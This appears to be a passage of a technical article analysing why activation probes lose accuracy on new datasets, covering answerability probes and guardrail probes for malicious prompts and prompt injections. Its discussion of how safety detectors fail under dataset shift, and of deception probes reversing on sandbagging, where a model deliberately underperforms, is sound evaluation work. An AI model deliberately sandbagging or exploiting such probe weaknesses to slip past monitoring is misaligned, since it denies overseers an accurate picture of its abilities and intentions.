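as long as the unanswerable mean is still the higher one. The average of the two movements determines where the threshold should go, and their difference affects the ranking.

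These changes increase the false-positive rate by a larger factor when the threshold is strict, especially changes in spread. At a threshold of 2.326, which flags 1% of answerable questions on the source, a rise of 1 in the answerable scores increases the false-positive rate to 9.2%, and doubling their spread increases it to 12.2%. At a threshold of 1, the same changes increase it from 15.9% to 50% and 30.9%. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, observed both effects when they replaced the language model under a frozen probe and kept the same prompts. The change in the harmless prompts' mean score accounted for the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 73% of 63 cases, and the changes in mean and standard deviation together did so in 90.5%.

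### Why a dataset might shift every score

If all the target activations share a component that shifts every score, that component could come from the prompt format, passage length, topic or writing style. It can be unrelated to answerability and almost perpendicular to the direction v̂. A component of length 20 at 87 degrees to v̂ still moves every score by about 1, enough to make the classifier in the example flag half of the answerable questions.

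There is good evidence that activations carry information about which dataset a text came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts and trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A linear classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from a single activation with 89.1% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing.

The probe for malicious prompts also partly used the same directions. Fomin took the 16 directions that best identified the dataset and found that they accounted for 9.2% of the norm of the probe's weight vector, against 0.4% for random sets of 16 directions. Removing them lowered accuracy on unseen datasets by an average of 1.75 percentage points, while removing random ones made almost no difference. The effect varied widely by dataset. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a dataset of attacks hidden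 in emails, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, where the attacks arrive in the output of tools. Apparently some of the directions that identify a dataset also help to identify attacks, so deleting them can also make attacks harder to detect. Fomin describes the results as consistent with an overlap between the two signals and doesn't claim to have proved a causal link.

A dataset therefore leaves a trace in the activations, and in this case part of the trace lies along the probe's direction. It is still conjecture that the trace shifts both classes by the same amount and that format, length or topic causes it. A new dataset could just as well shift one class more than the other. For example, long passages might make answerable questions look unanswerable, because the answer is harder to find, but have little effect on questions that have no answer.

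With labelled examples from both datasets, you can check whether the classes moved together. For each class, subtracting the source dataset's mean activation from the target's and projecting the difference onto v̂ gives *a* or *b* in the formulas above. If *a* and *b* are about equal, the change of dataset has mostly shifted both classes' scores by a similar amount.

Finding the cause requires an experiment that changes one property at a time, such as the prompt format, while keeping the questions and passages the same. Comparing two existing datasets can't isolate one property. For example, MuSiQue questions require several paragraphs where SQuAD 2.0 questions require one, and they also require a different kind of reasoning.

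### Separating a misplaced threshold from a lost ranking

The diagnosis requires a sample of labelled target examples, scored with the direction unchanged. The first step is to plot four histograms of the scores on one axis (answerable and unanswerable, source and target) and mark the frozen threshold. A shift moves both target histograms the same way by the same distance. The plot can also reveal details that summary numbers would not show, such as a second peak in the answerable scores that comes from one type of question.

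The next step is to compute the target AUROC and compare it with the source AUROC. If they are close, the classifier ranks the target examples about as well as it ranked the source examples, and a new threshold should work about as well as the old one did on the source. If the target AUROC is lower, some of the loss can't be recovered without changing the direction. Resampling the target examples with replacement and recomputing the AUROC many times shows roughly how much of the difference could be due to chance.

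The last step is to find the best threshold on the target and compare its results with those of the frozen threshold, using the same criterion for both. The total loss then splits into two parts:

source result − frozen result = (best target result − frozen result) + (source result − best target result)

Recalibration can recover the first bracket but not the second. If the two datasets have the same class mix, the second bracket is mostly due to the classifier ranking examples less accurately on the target dataset.

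Two versions of the two-normal example show why the split is necessary. In one, scores in both classes rise by 2, and in the other, answerable scores rise by 2 but unanswerable scores rise by only 1. The frozen threshold gives a macro-average F1 of 48.8% in the first case and 48.1% in the second, and flags 84.1% of the answerable questions in both. The best threshold restores the first to its original 84.1% but raises the second to only 69.1%. Lavi and colleagues' result on MuSiQue, a macro-average F1 of 48.7%, would fit either case.

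If the researcher picks the best target threshold and evaluates it on the same examples, it is a slightly unfair standard, because some of its advantage is luck. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the threshold on one half of the labelled examples and measuring it on the other. The class mix should also be the same on both datasets, or be made so by weighting, because F1 and accuracy depend on it.

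The positive and negative target examples also shouldn't differ in some irrelevant way, such as their source, because a high AUROC then means little. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, tested a detector of harmful prompts on text encoded in base64 and simple ciphers. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.89. When they encoded the harmless ones as well, it was 0.50 to 0.52. In the first test, the detector had mostly picked up on the encoding, which a simple statistic of character frequencies could detect almost perfectly.

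Finally, training a new probe on the target dataset can be useful. If the new probe ranks the examples well and the old probe doesn't, the activations still contain the signal, but in a different direction. If the new probe does badly too, either the activations at that layer don't separate the classes linearly or there weren't enough examples to train it.

### A test with a known answer

On real data, nobody knows in advance how much of a loss is due to a shift. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) therefore uses a constructed dataset of 1,200 examples in 64 dimensions, disturbed in known ways. The paper is about quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, but the constructed scores apply to any change between the data used to set a threshold and the data on which the threshold is used.

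Before any disturbance, the probe had an AUROC of 0.804 and an accuracy of 73.5%. A large shift left the AUROC unchanged but cut accuracy at the frozen threshold to 55.0%, close to guessing. Refitting only the threshold raised accuracy to 71.9%, recovering 91% of the loss. The remaining 9% comes from estimating the threshold afresh, not from damage to the ranking, because refitting the threshold on the undisturbed data also gave 71.9%.

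Attenuation weakens the signal relative to the noise around it. Reducing the signal to 0.3 times its original strength lowered the AUROC to 0.670 and accuracy to 57.9%. Attenuation is hard to tell from the shift by accuracy alone, but here refitting the threshold raised accuracy only to 63.5%. The new threshold recovered 37% of the loss relative to a probe retrained on the disturbed data. It recovered 17% under a milder attenuation, to 0.6 times the original strength, and 43% when that milder attenuation was combined with a shift.

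Varshney suggests another check for cases where the same inputs can be scored before and after the change. Regressing the new scores on the old ones gives a slope of 1 and a perfect fit if the change only shifted every score by the same amount. When the signal was reduced to 0.3 times its original strength, the slope was 0.45 and the old scores explained 72% of the variance in the new ones. The quality of the fit matters more than the slope, because a perfect line with any positive slope preserves the ranking. This check works for reformatted or paraphrased versions of the source examples but not for a new dataset, since a question in MuSiQue has no counterpart in SQuAD 2.0.

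Constructed data can validate the procedure, but it can't show how common each problem is. Varshney makes the same point about these tests.

### Shifts and lost rankings on real prompts

Luo and colleagues applied a similar comparison to their detector of harmful prompts. It isn't a linear probe. It inserts a few trained vectors into the system prompt, records how much attention the model's attention heads pay to them, and uses XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to turn these numbers into a score. They trained it on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, and tested it on rewritten and translated versions of those prompts and on WildJailbreak, a dataset of jailbreaks. For each they measured F1 at the source threshold of 0.5 and at a threshold chosen on a labelled part of the target data:

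| Test data | AUROC | F1 at the frozen threshold (%) | F1 at the new threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source dataset | 0.985 | 92.5 | 93.7 |
| Translated and back into English | 0.987 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 73.4 | 76.9 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 55.9 | 66.4 |
| Chinese | 0.802 | 73.1 | 71.9 |
| French | 0.778 | 68.8 | 74.9 |

In Luo and colleagues' results, most of the loss in F1 isn't due to a misplaced threshold. On WildJailbreak, F1 at the frozen threshold falls by 36.6 points, and the new threshold recovers only 10.5 of them. On the Chinese prompts, the new threshold makes F1 slightly worse. Luo and colleagues conclude that thresholds fail before rankings, because F1 falls by more than the AUROC, which drops by 13.5 points on WildJailbreak. But points of F1 and points of AUROC are different units, so the two drops can't be compared directly.

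Some of what looks like a threshold problem also started on the source dataset, where XGBoost's output already wasn't a calibrated probability. After Luo and colleagues fitted a Platt curve on source data alone, F1 on WildJailbreak rose to 66.7%, compared with 67.8% at the best possible threshold. On the test sets where the AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.86, this gap was 0.6 to 2.0 points. With the classes weighted equally, the gap on WildJailbreak was 0.6 points (79.0% against 79.6%). A well-chosen source threshold seems to have transferred fairly well in these tests, and the lower F1 mostly reflects a worse ranking and a different class mix.

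*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* reports that a threshold tuned on one style of medical question doesn't transfer to another, even where the AUROC does. For Gemma-2-2B, a probe trained on questions in textbook language to predict whether the model will answer correctly had an AUROC of 0.733 on such questions and 0.753 on versions phrased the way a patient would ask them, so it ranked questions about as well in both styles. Across the paper's models, accuracy at a fixed cut-off of 0.5 ranged from 64% to 74% on textbook language and from 54% to 68% on the other styles. The AUROC also fell on some of those other styles, so the threshold explains only part of the difference.

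### Leaving out one dataset at a time

The usual way to test a probe is to mix several datasets, train on part of the mixture and test on the rest. Every test prompt then comes from a dataset the probe has seen, so the result is little evidence of how the probe will do on new ones. Fomin instead used leave-one-dataset-out testing: he trained the probe on all datasets except one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The 18 datasets took 17 rounds because Fomin merged two that shared a system prompt.

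The probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when tested the usual way, on the mixture of datasets, and 0.912 with leave-one-dataset-out testing. The AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.920 for Gemma-3-27B, from 0.998 to 0.845 for Qwen-3.5-4B, and from 0.998 to 0.829 for Qwen-3.5-2B. The four models' AUROCs were within 0.003 of each other on the mixture but up to 0.091 apart on unseen datasets. The models could differ far more on single datasets. The most extreme case was InjecAgent, where the probe at the default threshold caught 98.9% of attacks with Llama and none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

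One reason for the gap is that 11 of the 17 datasets contained only malicious or only benign prompts. A probe can classify these correctly by recognising the dataset, for example by treating anything that looks like an Enron email as harmless, without learning anything about attacks. This can't be the only reason, because on the five datasets with a reasonable mix of both classes, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when the probe had never seen the dataset.

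Fomin computed the AUROC that fell to 0.912 from the combined predictions of all 17 rounds, so shifts in scores between datasets could have lowered it even if the ranking within each dataset was intact. Suppose that a benign prompt scores 0 and a malicious one 2 in one dataset, while in another the scores are 3 and 5. The ranking within each dataset is perfect, but in the combined data the malicious prompt with a score of 2 ranks below the benign prompt with a score of 3. Only three of the four pairs of benign and malicious prompts are then in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

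The AUROCs for individual datasets with both classes ranged from 0.994 for one called safeguard to 0.655 for BIPIA, in which attackers hide instructions in emails, code and tables. The classifier's scores rank BIPIA's examples poorly, and recalibration can't repair that. If those scores followed two normal distributions with equal spreads, no threshold could classify more than about 61% of each class correctly at once.

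The threshold with the highest F1 also differed between datasets. It was 0.01 for BIPIA and for a dataset called deepset, but 0.73 for one called jayavibhav. The BIPIA figure isn't very informative, because 95% of its prompts are malicious and flagging every prompt gives an F1 of 97.6%. Deepset is better evidence of a shift, because only 37% of its prompts are malicious and flagging every prompt would give an F1 of just 54%. Using 0.5 instead of the best threshold lowered F1 by 8 points on deepset, but by less than 1 point on jayavibhav and safeguard.

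AUROC is undefined for a dataset with only one class, and a low recall is ambiguous. At a threshold of 0.5, Fomin's probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. A lower threshold would catch more of HarmBench's requests, but HarmBench has no harmless requests of the same kind for checking whether that threshold would flag many of them too.

The choice of activation also matters, and its effect is hard to predict. Taking the activation at the last token of the prompt template instead of at the end of the user's message raised recall on HarmBench from 43% to 65% but cut recall on LLMail from 71% to 29%. No layer or position was best for every dataset.

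Even leave-one-dataset-out testing can overestimate accuracy on a new dataset if a similar dataset stays in the training data. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the training examples or training the classifier to ignore which dataset a prompt came from. They changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

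If the source data consists of several datasets, leave-one-dataset-out testing is worth doing before a threshold goes into use. It shows how much the best threshold tends to vary between datasets and how often the classifier ranks examples poorly. If the best thresholds range from 0.01 to 0.73, a single fixed threshold can't be expected to be reliable on the next dataset.

### Reversed rankings

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the positive class tends to score lower than the negative one. On prompts translated into Japanese, Luo and colleagues' XGBoost detector had an AUROC of 0.228. Linear classifiers using the same attention measurements had AUROCs between 0.01 and 0.08. Both methods had reached about 0.98 on the source dataset, so a good source AUROC didn't predict which method would transfer. Luo and colleagues partly blame the translation, which made the prompts' wording much more uniform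 than in the English originals, and they don't treat the result as clean evidence of a failure to understand Japanese.

Deception probes can reverse as well. Logistic-regression probes trained on honest and deceptive roleplaying dialogues gave AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately answers test questions badly. This happened in all five open models tested, which had 1 to 9 billion parameters. A larger model had written the responses, so the result is weak evidence about probes on that model or on text that the small models write themselves.

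The reversal may be due to a difference in format, since the roleplaying data consists of free-form conversations and the sandbagging data consists of multiple-choice answers. Probes trained on the sandbagging data separated its classes almost perfectly even in the smallest model, which suggests that the classes differ in something simpler than deception. Neither fact proves that format caused the reversal.

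A reversed ranking still contains information. Multiplying every score by −1 turns an AUROC of *A* into 1 − *A*, so the sandbagging results would become 0.73 to 0.84. The threshold must then be reset because the scores have changed sign.

It is hard to know when to do this. In the two-normal example with equal classes, swapping the score distributions of the answerable and unanswerable questions leaves the overall distribution unchanged. Half of the scores are still centred on 0 and half on 2, so no amount of unlabelled target data can reveal the swap.

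A few labels are enough to detect a strong reversal. If the AUROC is 0.2, the classifier has an 80% chance of scoring a random positive example below a random negative one. Among 20 separate pairs, the chance that at least half are in the right order is about 0.3%. Detecting an AUROC of 0.45 would take many more labels, and flipping the scores would only raise it to 0.55.

The sign that works for one dataset may be wrong for the next. Researchers trained probes on the same five models, using one of three deception datasets at a time, and tested each probe on the other two datasets. The AUROC was below 0.5 in 11 of the 30 combinations of model, training dataset and test dataset. Flipping the sign of every probe would have improved those 11 results and made almost all of the others worse.

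## Answerability thresholds moved between four question-answering datasets

When Lavi and colleagues applied their SQuAD 2.0 threshold to MuSiQue, macro-average F1 fell to 48.6%. The threshold could have been misplaced, or the direction could have stopped ranking the questions correctly. When they kept the direction but chose a new threshold using labelled MuSiQue questions, macro-average F1 rose to 77.0%, almost the same as the 77.1% they got with a direction derived from MuSiQue itself. So on this pair of datasets, nearly all of the loss came from the threshold.

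Lavi and colleagues repeated the test on two models for every pairing of four datasets. The threshold explains most of the loss overall, but little of it in some pairs. Several of the paper's comparisons also make the direction look better than it is.

### The datasets and the test

Besides SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, the experiment uses RepLiQA and Natural Questions (NQ). RepLiQA's questions are about documents that people wrote for the dataset and don't appear on the web, so a model can't have learned the answers in training. NQ pairs questions that people typed into Google with Wikipedia paragraphs.

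SQuAD 2.0 and RepLiQA come with unanswerable questions. For NQ and MuSiQue, Lavi and colleagues use versions by Slobodkin and colleagues, who made questions unanswerable by replacing all or part of the passage. In NQ, they used the paragraph from the same article that was closest in meaning to the question, leaving out the one annotators had marked as containing the answer. For example, a question about when the NBA added the three-point line comes with a paragraph about a soccer league that also had one. In MuSiQue, they replaced one or more of the paragraphs needed for the answer with similar ones that don't help.

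The frozen threshold is the one whose point on the ROC curve is closest to the top-left corner, using the source dataset's 800 validation examples. Recalibration applies the same rule to the target dataset's 800 validation examples. With 1,000 test questions per class, a recall of 77% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so very small differences below don't mean much.

### Two opposite failures

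The two largest failures on Llama-3-8B-Instruct involve the same two datasets in opposite roles (all figures are percentages):

| Source → target | Threshold | Answerable recall | Answerable precision | Unanswerable recall | Unanswerable precision | Macro-average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD → MuSiQue | Frozen | 16.4 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 53.9 | 48.6 |
| SQuAD → MuSiQue | Recalibrated | 77.2 | 76.8 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
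| MuSiQue → SQuAD | Frozen | 99.6 | 55.0 | 18.5 | 97.9 | 51.0 |
| MuSiQue → SQuAD | Recalibrated | 87.0 | 79.9 | 78.1 | 85.7 | 82.5 |

The SQuAD threshold is far too low for MuSiQue. It flags 979 of the 1,000 unanswerable questions, but also 836 of the 1,000 answerable ones. Its F1 of 69.6% on the unanswerable class is only slightly higher than flagging every question would give. Recalibration removes 608 false alarms but misses 212 more unanswerable questions, which is about three fewer false alarms for each extra miss.

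The MuSiQue threshold is far too high for SQuAD 2.0. At that threshold, the classifier wrongly flags only 4 answerable questions, but it misses 815 of the 1,000 unanswerable ones. The new threshold catches 596 more unanswerable questions and adds 126 false alarms.

The published recalls also give a rough estimate of how far the threshold had to move, if the scores of MuSiQue's answerable questions are normally distributed. The SQuAD threshold has 16.4% of these scores below it, which puts it 0.98 standard deviations below their mean. The recalibrated threshold has 77.2% below it, which puts it 0.75 standard deviations above the mean. The threshold therefore had to rise by about 1.7 standard deviations.

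For the unanswerable questions, the same calculation gives a rise of 1.3 of their standard deviations. Since it is the same rise, their scores must be about 1.3 times as spread out. Measured in answerable standard deviations, the two class means are then 0.75 + 0.73 × 1.32 = 1.71 apart, and

AUROC = Φ(1.71 / √(1 + 1.32²)) ≈ 0.85

The paper reports neither estimate, and gives AUROC only when the source and target datasets are the same. For MuSiQue's own direction, the recalls of 76.5% and 77.8% also imply an AUROC of about 0.85 if the spreads are equal, while the paper's validation ROC curve has an AUROC of 0.91. The normal assumption may therefore give somewhat low values, but the SQuAD direction seems to rank MuSiQue questions about as well as MuSiQue's own direction does.

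In the other case, the threshold had to fall by about 1.5 standard deviations of the answerable scores, and the estimated AUROC is 0.91, the same as for SQuAD's own direction.

Both failures would make sense if MuSiQue questions, answerable or not, tend to score higher than SQuAD questions. MuSiQue's longer passages or multi-step questions could be responsible, but Lavi and colleagues plot the distributions without testing a cause.

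### The other pairs

The table below shows the results for Llama in all twelve pairs. Each recall cell gives answerable recall, then unanswerable recall. The last three columns compare the recalibrated direction with a direction derived from the target dataset and with a logistic-regression classifier trained on the source. For the recalibrated NQ direction, the answerable recalls marked ≈ are calculated from other published figures because the printed ones are probably wrong.

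| Source → target (Llama) | Recalls, frozen | Recalls, recalibrated | F1, frozen | F1, recalibrated | F1, target's own direction | F1, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD → RepLiQA | 92.9 / 90.5 | 90.9 / 92.0 | 91.7 | 91.5 | 96.4 | 73.4 |
| SQuAD → NQ | 67.1 / 84.7 | 76.1 / 78.7 | 75.7 | 77.4 | 78.6 | 75.3 |
| SQuAD → MuSiQue | 16.4 / 97.9 | 77.2 / 76.7 | 48.6 | 77.0 | 77.1 | 53.8 |
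| RepLiQA → SQuAD | 90.1 / 72.5 | 81.3 / 81.5 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.7 | 63.6 |
| RepLiQA → NQ | 67.6 / 84.4 | 76.2 / 79.5 | 75.8 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 76.3 |
| RepLiQA → MuSiQue | 21.3 / 97.0 | 74.3 / 76.3 | 52.3 | 75.3 | 77.1 | 68.9 |
| NQ → SQuAD | 92.6 / 68.7 | ≈85 / 78.3 | 80.4 | 81.7 | 82.7 | 72.4 |
| NQ → RepLiQA | 97.8 / 84.7 | ≈91 / 93.2 | 91.2 | 92.3 | 96.4 | 88.4 |
| NQ → MuSiQue | 28.2 / 96.0 | ≈74 / 80.3 | 57.2 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 72.2 |
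| MuSiQue → SQuAD | 99.6 / 18.5 | 87.0 / 78.1 | 51.0 | 82.5 | 82.7 | 44.3 |
| MuSiQue → RepLiQA | 99.9 / 37.0 | 90.7 / 91.0 | 65.0 | 90.8 | 96.4 | 50.2 |
| MuSiQue → NQ | 96.7 / 28.0 | 78.8 / 75.2 | 57.3 | 77.0 | 78.6 | 51.9 |

Llama's bad results all involve MuSiQue. The thresholds from the other three datasets are too low for MuSiQue, and the MuSiQue threshold is too high for them. Between SQuAD, RepLiQA and NQ, the frozen threshold works fairly well, and recalibrating it adds at most two points. On RepLiQA, the SQuAD threshold gave well-balanced recalls, and recalibration lowered F1 by 0.2 points, which is within the noise.

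Gemma-3-12B-IT behaves differently in some pairs:

| Source → target (Gemma) | Recalls, frozen | Recalls, recalibrated | F1, frozen | F1, recalibrated | F1, target's own direction | F1, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD → RepLiQA | 80.8 / 94.9 | 90.8 / 89.0 | 87.8 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 78.6 |
| SQuAD → NQ | 63.4 / 89.8 | 82.5 / 80.4 | 76.2 | 81.5 | 80.6 | 76.7 |
| SQuAD → MuSiQue | 23.0 / 96.5 | 79.1 / 75.9 | 53.5 | 77.5 | 75.9 | 61.1 |
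| RepLiQA → SQuAD | 79.7 / 77.9 | 81.7 / 76.3 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 84.2 | 64.5 |
| RepLiQA → NQ | 61.5 / 90.3 | 72.9 / 83.1 | 75.4 | 77.9 | 80.6 | 70.7 |
| RepLiQA → MuSiQue | 21.2 / 94.7 | 68.4 / 74.2 | 51.4 | 71.3 | 75.9 | 60.2 |
| NQ → SQuAD | 94.6 / 60.5 | 86.5 / 76.3 | 76.9 | 81.3 | 84.2 | 74.5 |
| NQ → RepLiQA | 90.3 / 67.4 | 85.8 / 75.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| NQ → MuSiQue | 52.0 / 87.5 | 74.0 / 74.3 | 68.8 | 74.2 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
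| MuSiQue → SQuAD | 97.3 / 42.1 | 81.4 / 64.0 | 67.2 | 72.5 | 84.2 | 48.2 |
| MuSiQue → RepLiQA | 98.4 / 59.5 | 86.8 / 84.3 | 78.1 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 59.8 |
| MuSiQue → NQ | 82.7 / 74.4 | 78.0 / 79.7 | 78.5 | 78.8 | 80.6 | 62.8 |

Lavi and colleagues conclude that when the direction seems not to generalize, the problem is the decision boundary, not the quality of the signal. Llama's results fit this conclusion well. Its average F1 on unseen datasets is 69.0% with frozen thresholds, 81.8% after recalibration, and 83.7% with each dataset's own direction, so a new threshold recovers 87% of the loss.

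For Gemma, the corresponding averages are 72.6%, 79.2% and 82.4%, and recalibration recovers 67% of the loss, though much less in some pairs. With the MuSiQue direction on SQuAD 2.0, the frozen threshold loses 17.0 points compared with SQuAD's own direction, and recalibration recovers only 5.3 of them. Under the same normal assumption as before, the AUROC for this pair is about 0.77, compared with 0.91 for Llama. Gemma's MuSiQue direction comes from a different token position than its other three directions, which might be part of the reason.

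Raw thresholds can't be carried over from one model to another, because Llama's four source thresholds lie between −0.40 and 0.79, while Gemma's lie between about 14,000 and 40,000.

### A probable misprint

In the paper's appendix, the recalibrated results for the NQ direction on Llama are almost the same as the frozen ones. On MuSiQue, answerable recall goes from 28.2% to 29.3%, and unanswerable recall from 96.0% to 95.8%. The rule that Lavi and colleagues use should not have picked this threshold, because the resulting point is √(0.707² + 0.042²) = 0.708 from the ROC corner, slightly farther than the 0.707 obtained by flagging questions by coin toss.

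The heatmaps in the main text of the March 2026 version instead show an unanswerable recall of 80.3% and a macro-average F1 of 77.1% for the same case. Together, these imply an answerable recall of about 74%, similar to the other directions.

Two other numbers in the paper are consistent with the heatmaps. The largest gain from recalibration reported in the text, averaged per target dataset, is 23.7 points. Llama's average gain on MuSiQue is 23.8 points with the heatmap value but only 17.4 with the appendix value. A separate table gives a mean recalibrated F1 of 82.30%, which matches the mean of Llama's sixteen heatmap values. With the appendix row, the mean would be 80.9%.

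The appendix row is therefore almost certainly a mistake, and it was already in the September 2025 version. For all three targets, the printed answerable recall is slightly higher and the unanswerable recall slightly lower than the frozen threshold gives. A slightly higher NQ threshold, used unchanged on every dataset, would produce this pattern, so perhaps results from another run ended up in the table.

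### How large the direction's advantage is

In the paper, recall on unanswerable questions falls on unseen datasets by an average of 30.2 points for the logistic-regression classifier but by only 7.4 points for the direction with a frozen threshold (7.9 according to the heatmaps).

But a threshold that is too low raises this recall. The SQuAD threshold flags almost everything in MuSiQue, so recall reaches 97.9%, which counts as 20 points better than the 77.8% from MuSiQue's own direction. Recalibration corrects the threshold but lowers recall to 76.7%, so the classifier appears to get worse on this measure.

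Macro-average F1 counts mistakes on both classes, and the direction's advantage is much smaller there:

| Measure, averaged over the 24 unseen pairs | Classifier | Direction, frozen threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable recall (%) | 56.5 | 74.8 | 18.3 |
| Macro-average F1 (%) | 67.3 | 70.8 | 3.5 |

The paper's average F1 advantage of 8.14 points covers only SQuAD, RepLiQA and NQ as targets. The paper also reports an exception on MuSiQue, where the classifier does better by 12.3 points with Llama and 8.5 with Gemma.

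A frozen direction also does worse than prompting the model. One baseline prompt tells the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage doesn't contain the answer, and GPT-4o mini judges whether the reply is an abstention. This baseline needs no training examples and averages about 74% macro-average F1, compared with 70.8% for the frozen direction. The claim that the direction generalizes better than prompting therefore depends on recalibration, which raises the direction's average to 80.5%.

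Recalibration uses labels from the target dataset, and as far as the paper describes, only the direction gets them. Lavi and colleagues train the classifier on the source's training and validation sets combined, then test it elsewhere without changing its threshold. The recalibrated direction's lead of 13.2 points over this classifier is therefore partly due to 800 labelled target examples that the classifier never had. (The paper's introduction gives 9.73% as the improved figure after recalibration. This equals the average gain that recalibration brings, and isn't the lead over the classifier.)

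The classifier would probably benefit from a new threshold too. In a balanced test set, answerable recall can be calculated from unanswerable recall and macro-average F1. With Llama, this means the classifier trained on SQuAD recognised about 24% of MuSiQue's answerable questions. If its scores for each class are roughly normal with equal spreads, the best threshold would raise F1 from 53.8% to about 70%, compared with 77.0% for the recalibrated direction. Under the same assumption, the classifier trained on RepLiQA would improve from 63.6% to about 79% on SQuAD, compared with 81.4% for the recalibrated direction. These estimates cover only two pairs, but they suggest that the direction transfers better and that a good part of its lead after recalibration comes from the labels used to recalibrate it.

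The significance tests don't resolve this. Lavi and colleagues used a permutation test and McNemar's test, which looks at the questions that exactly one of the two methods gets right. They counted the pairs in which the direction was significantly more accurate than the classifier:

| | Llama, permutation | Llama, McNemar | Gemma, permutation | Gemma, McNemar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen threshold | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
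| Recalibrated threshold | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The tests show that many of the differences are too large to be chance, but not whether the better direction or the extra labels produced those in the second row. The counts also leave out significant wins for the classifier. With frozen thresholds, the classifier had the higher F1 in 9 of the 24 pairs. With Gemma, the NQ-trained classifier, without using any target labels, beat the recalibrated direction on RepLiQA, 88.7% to 80.8%, and on MuSiQue, 77.8% to 74.2%.

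### Earlier answerability probes

In 2023, Slobodkin and colleagues tested their probes across SQuAD, NQ and MuSiQue and found that F1 dropped on unseen datasets. They still concluded that the probes had largely detected an abstract property, because F1 stayed well above that of probes trained on the first layer, where activations don't yet reflect the context.

A transferred probe could easily beat the first-layer probes without being useful, because the first-layer probes had F1 scores of only 15% to 48% on the unanswerable class. Labelling every question unanswerable would have scored 66.7% on Slobodkin and colleagues' SQuAD test set, 57.4% on MuSiQue and 81.6% on NQ, where 69% of the test questions were unanswerable. Even when they trained and tested on NQ, the last-layer probes reached only 85.5% to 87.3% with a plain prompt. The margins over labelling everything unanswerable were more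 convincing on SQuAD and MuSiQue, at 16 points or more.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tried more varied targets. They trained linear probes on 2,000 SQuAD examples, using activations from Gemma 2, and tested them on four other datasets. One has short news-like passages, another has yes-or-no questions, and a third has equations in which a variable may be undefined. The fourth has questions about the age of a person in the passage, who is either a well-known actor or someone with an invented name.

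The probes were about 90% accurate on SQuAD, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely. At layer 31 they did well on the equation questions and badly on the celebrity questions. Accuracy also varied strongly between ten probes trained on different random samples of SQuAD, even though their directions were very similar, possibly because many target scores lay close to the threshold, where a small change in the probe reverses many decisions. Heindrich and colleagues report accuracy but not AUROC, so we can't tell from their results whether this or poor ranking was the problem.

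They also tested single features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. The best features reached about 80% accuracy on SQuAD and transferred just as inconsistently. Every dataset had some feature that was more than 80% accurate on it, but searching on SQuAD usually didn't find that feature. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it did no better than the best single feature.

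Heindrich and colleagues reworded the instructions around the SQuAD passages in five ways, for example calling the passage an "excerpt" and the question an "inquiry". Neither the probes nor the features were sensitive to the changes. At least for these probes, then, small differences in prompt wording are unlikely to cause large score shifts between datasets. The test didn't cover longer passages or different kinds of questions.

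### Questions that are unanswerable for other reasons

Lavi and colleagues also applied their four directions to two datasets, SelfAware and CREPE, where the problem isn't a fact missing from a passage. In SelfAware, questions are unanswerable because, for example, scientists disagree or the answer is a matter of taste. CREPE contains questions from online forums, some of which assume something false.

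| Source of the direction | SelfAware F1, frozen (%) | SelfAware F1, recalibrated (%) | CREPE F1, frozen (%) | CREPE F1, recalibrated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 56.7 | 74.5 | 46.0 | 61.9 |
| RepLiQA | 54.1 | 78.7 | 36.9 | 61.2 |
| NQ | 56.7 | 74.3 | 42.7 | 60.4 |
| MuSiQue | 46.0 | 71.3 | 35.6 | 59.1 |

The frozen thresholds again do poorly, and on SelfAware a new threshold recovers much of the lost performance. The recalibrated results are harder to judge because the paper doesn't specify the class mix or whether F1 is the macro-average. If it is the macro-average and the classes are balanced, random guessing gives 50%, so the directions separate the classes usefully on SelfAware but only weakly on CREPE. If the two classes' scores are also normally distributed with equal spread, an F1 of 61% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. No threshold could then do much better, and detecting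 false assumptions would need a different direction.

CREPE is probably harder because a question with a false assumption often has a good reply, which is to point out that the assumption is false. The directions, however, come from examples in which the right response is to abstain.

### Wrong labels among the errors

The manual check of 100 errors gives some idea of how far the labels themselves limit these scores. Lavi and colleagues took 25 errors from each class in SQuAD and NQ and sorted them by cause:

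| Cause | SQuAD, answerable | SQuAD, unanswerable | NQ, answerable | NQ, unanswerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The direction was wrong | 14 | 20 | 7 | 12 | 53 |
| The label was wrong | 5 | 3 | 7 | 11 | 26 |
| The answer is in the passage but not clearly linked to the question | 3 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 12 |
| Faulty grammar or wording | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
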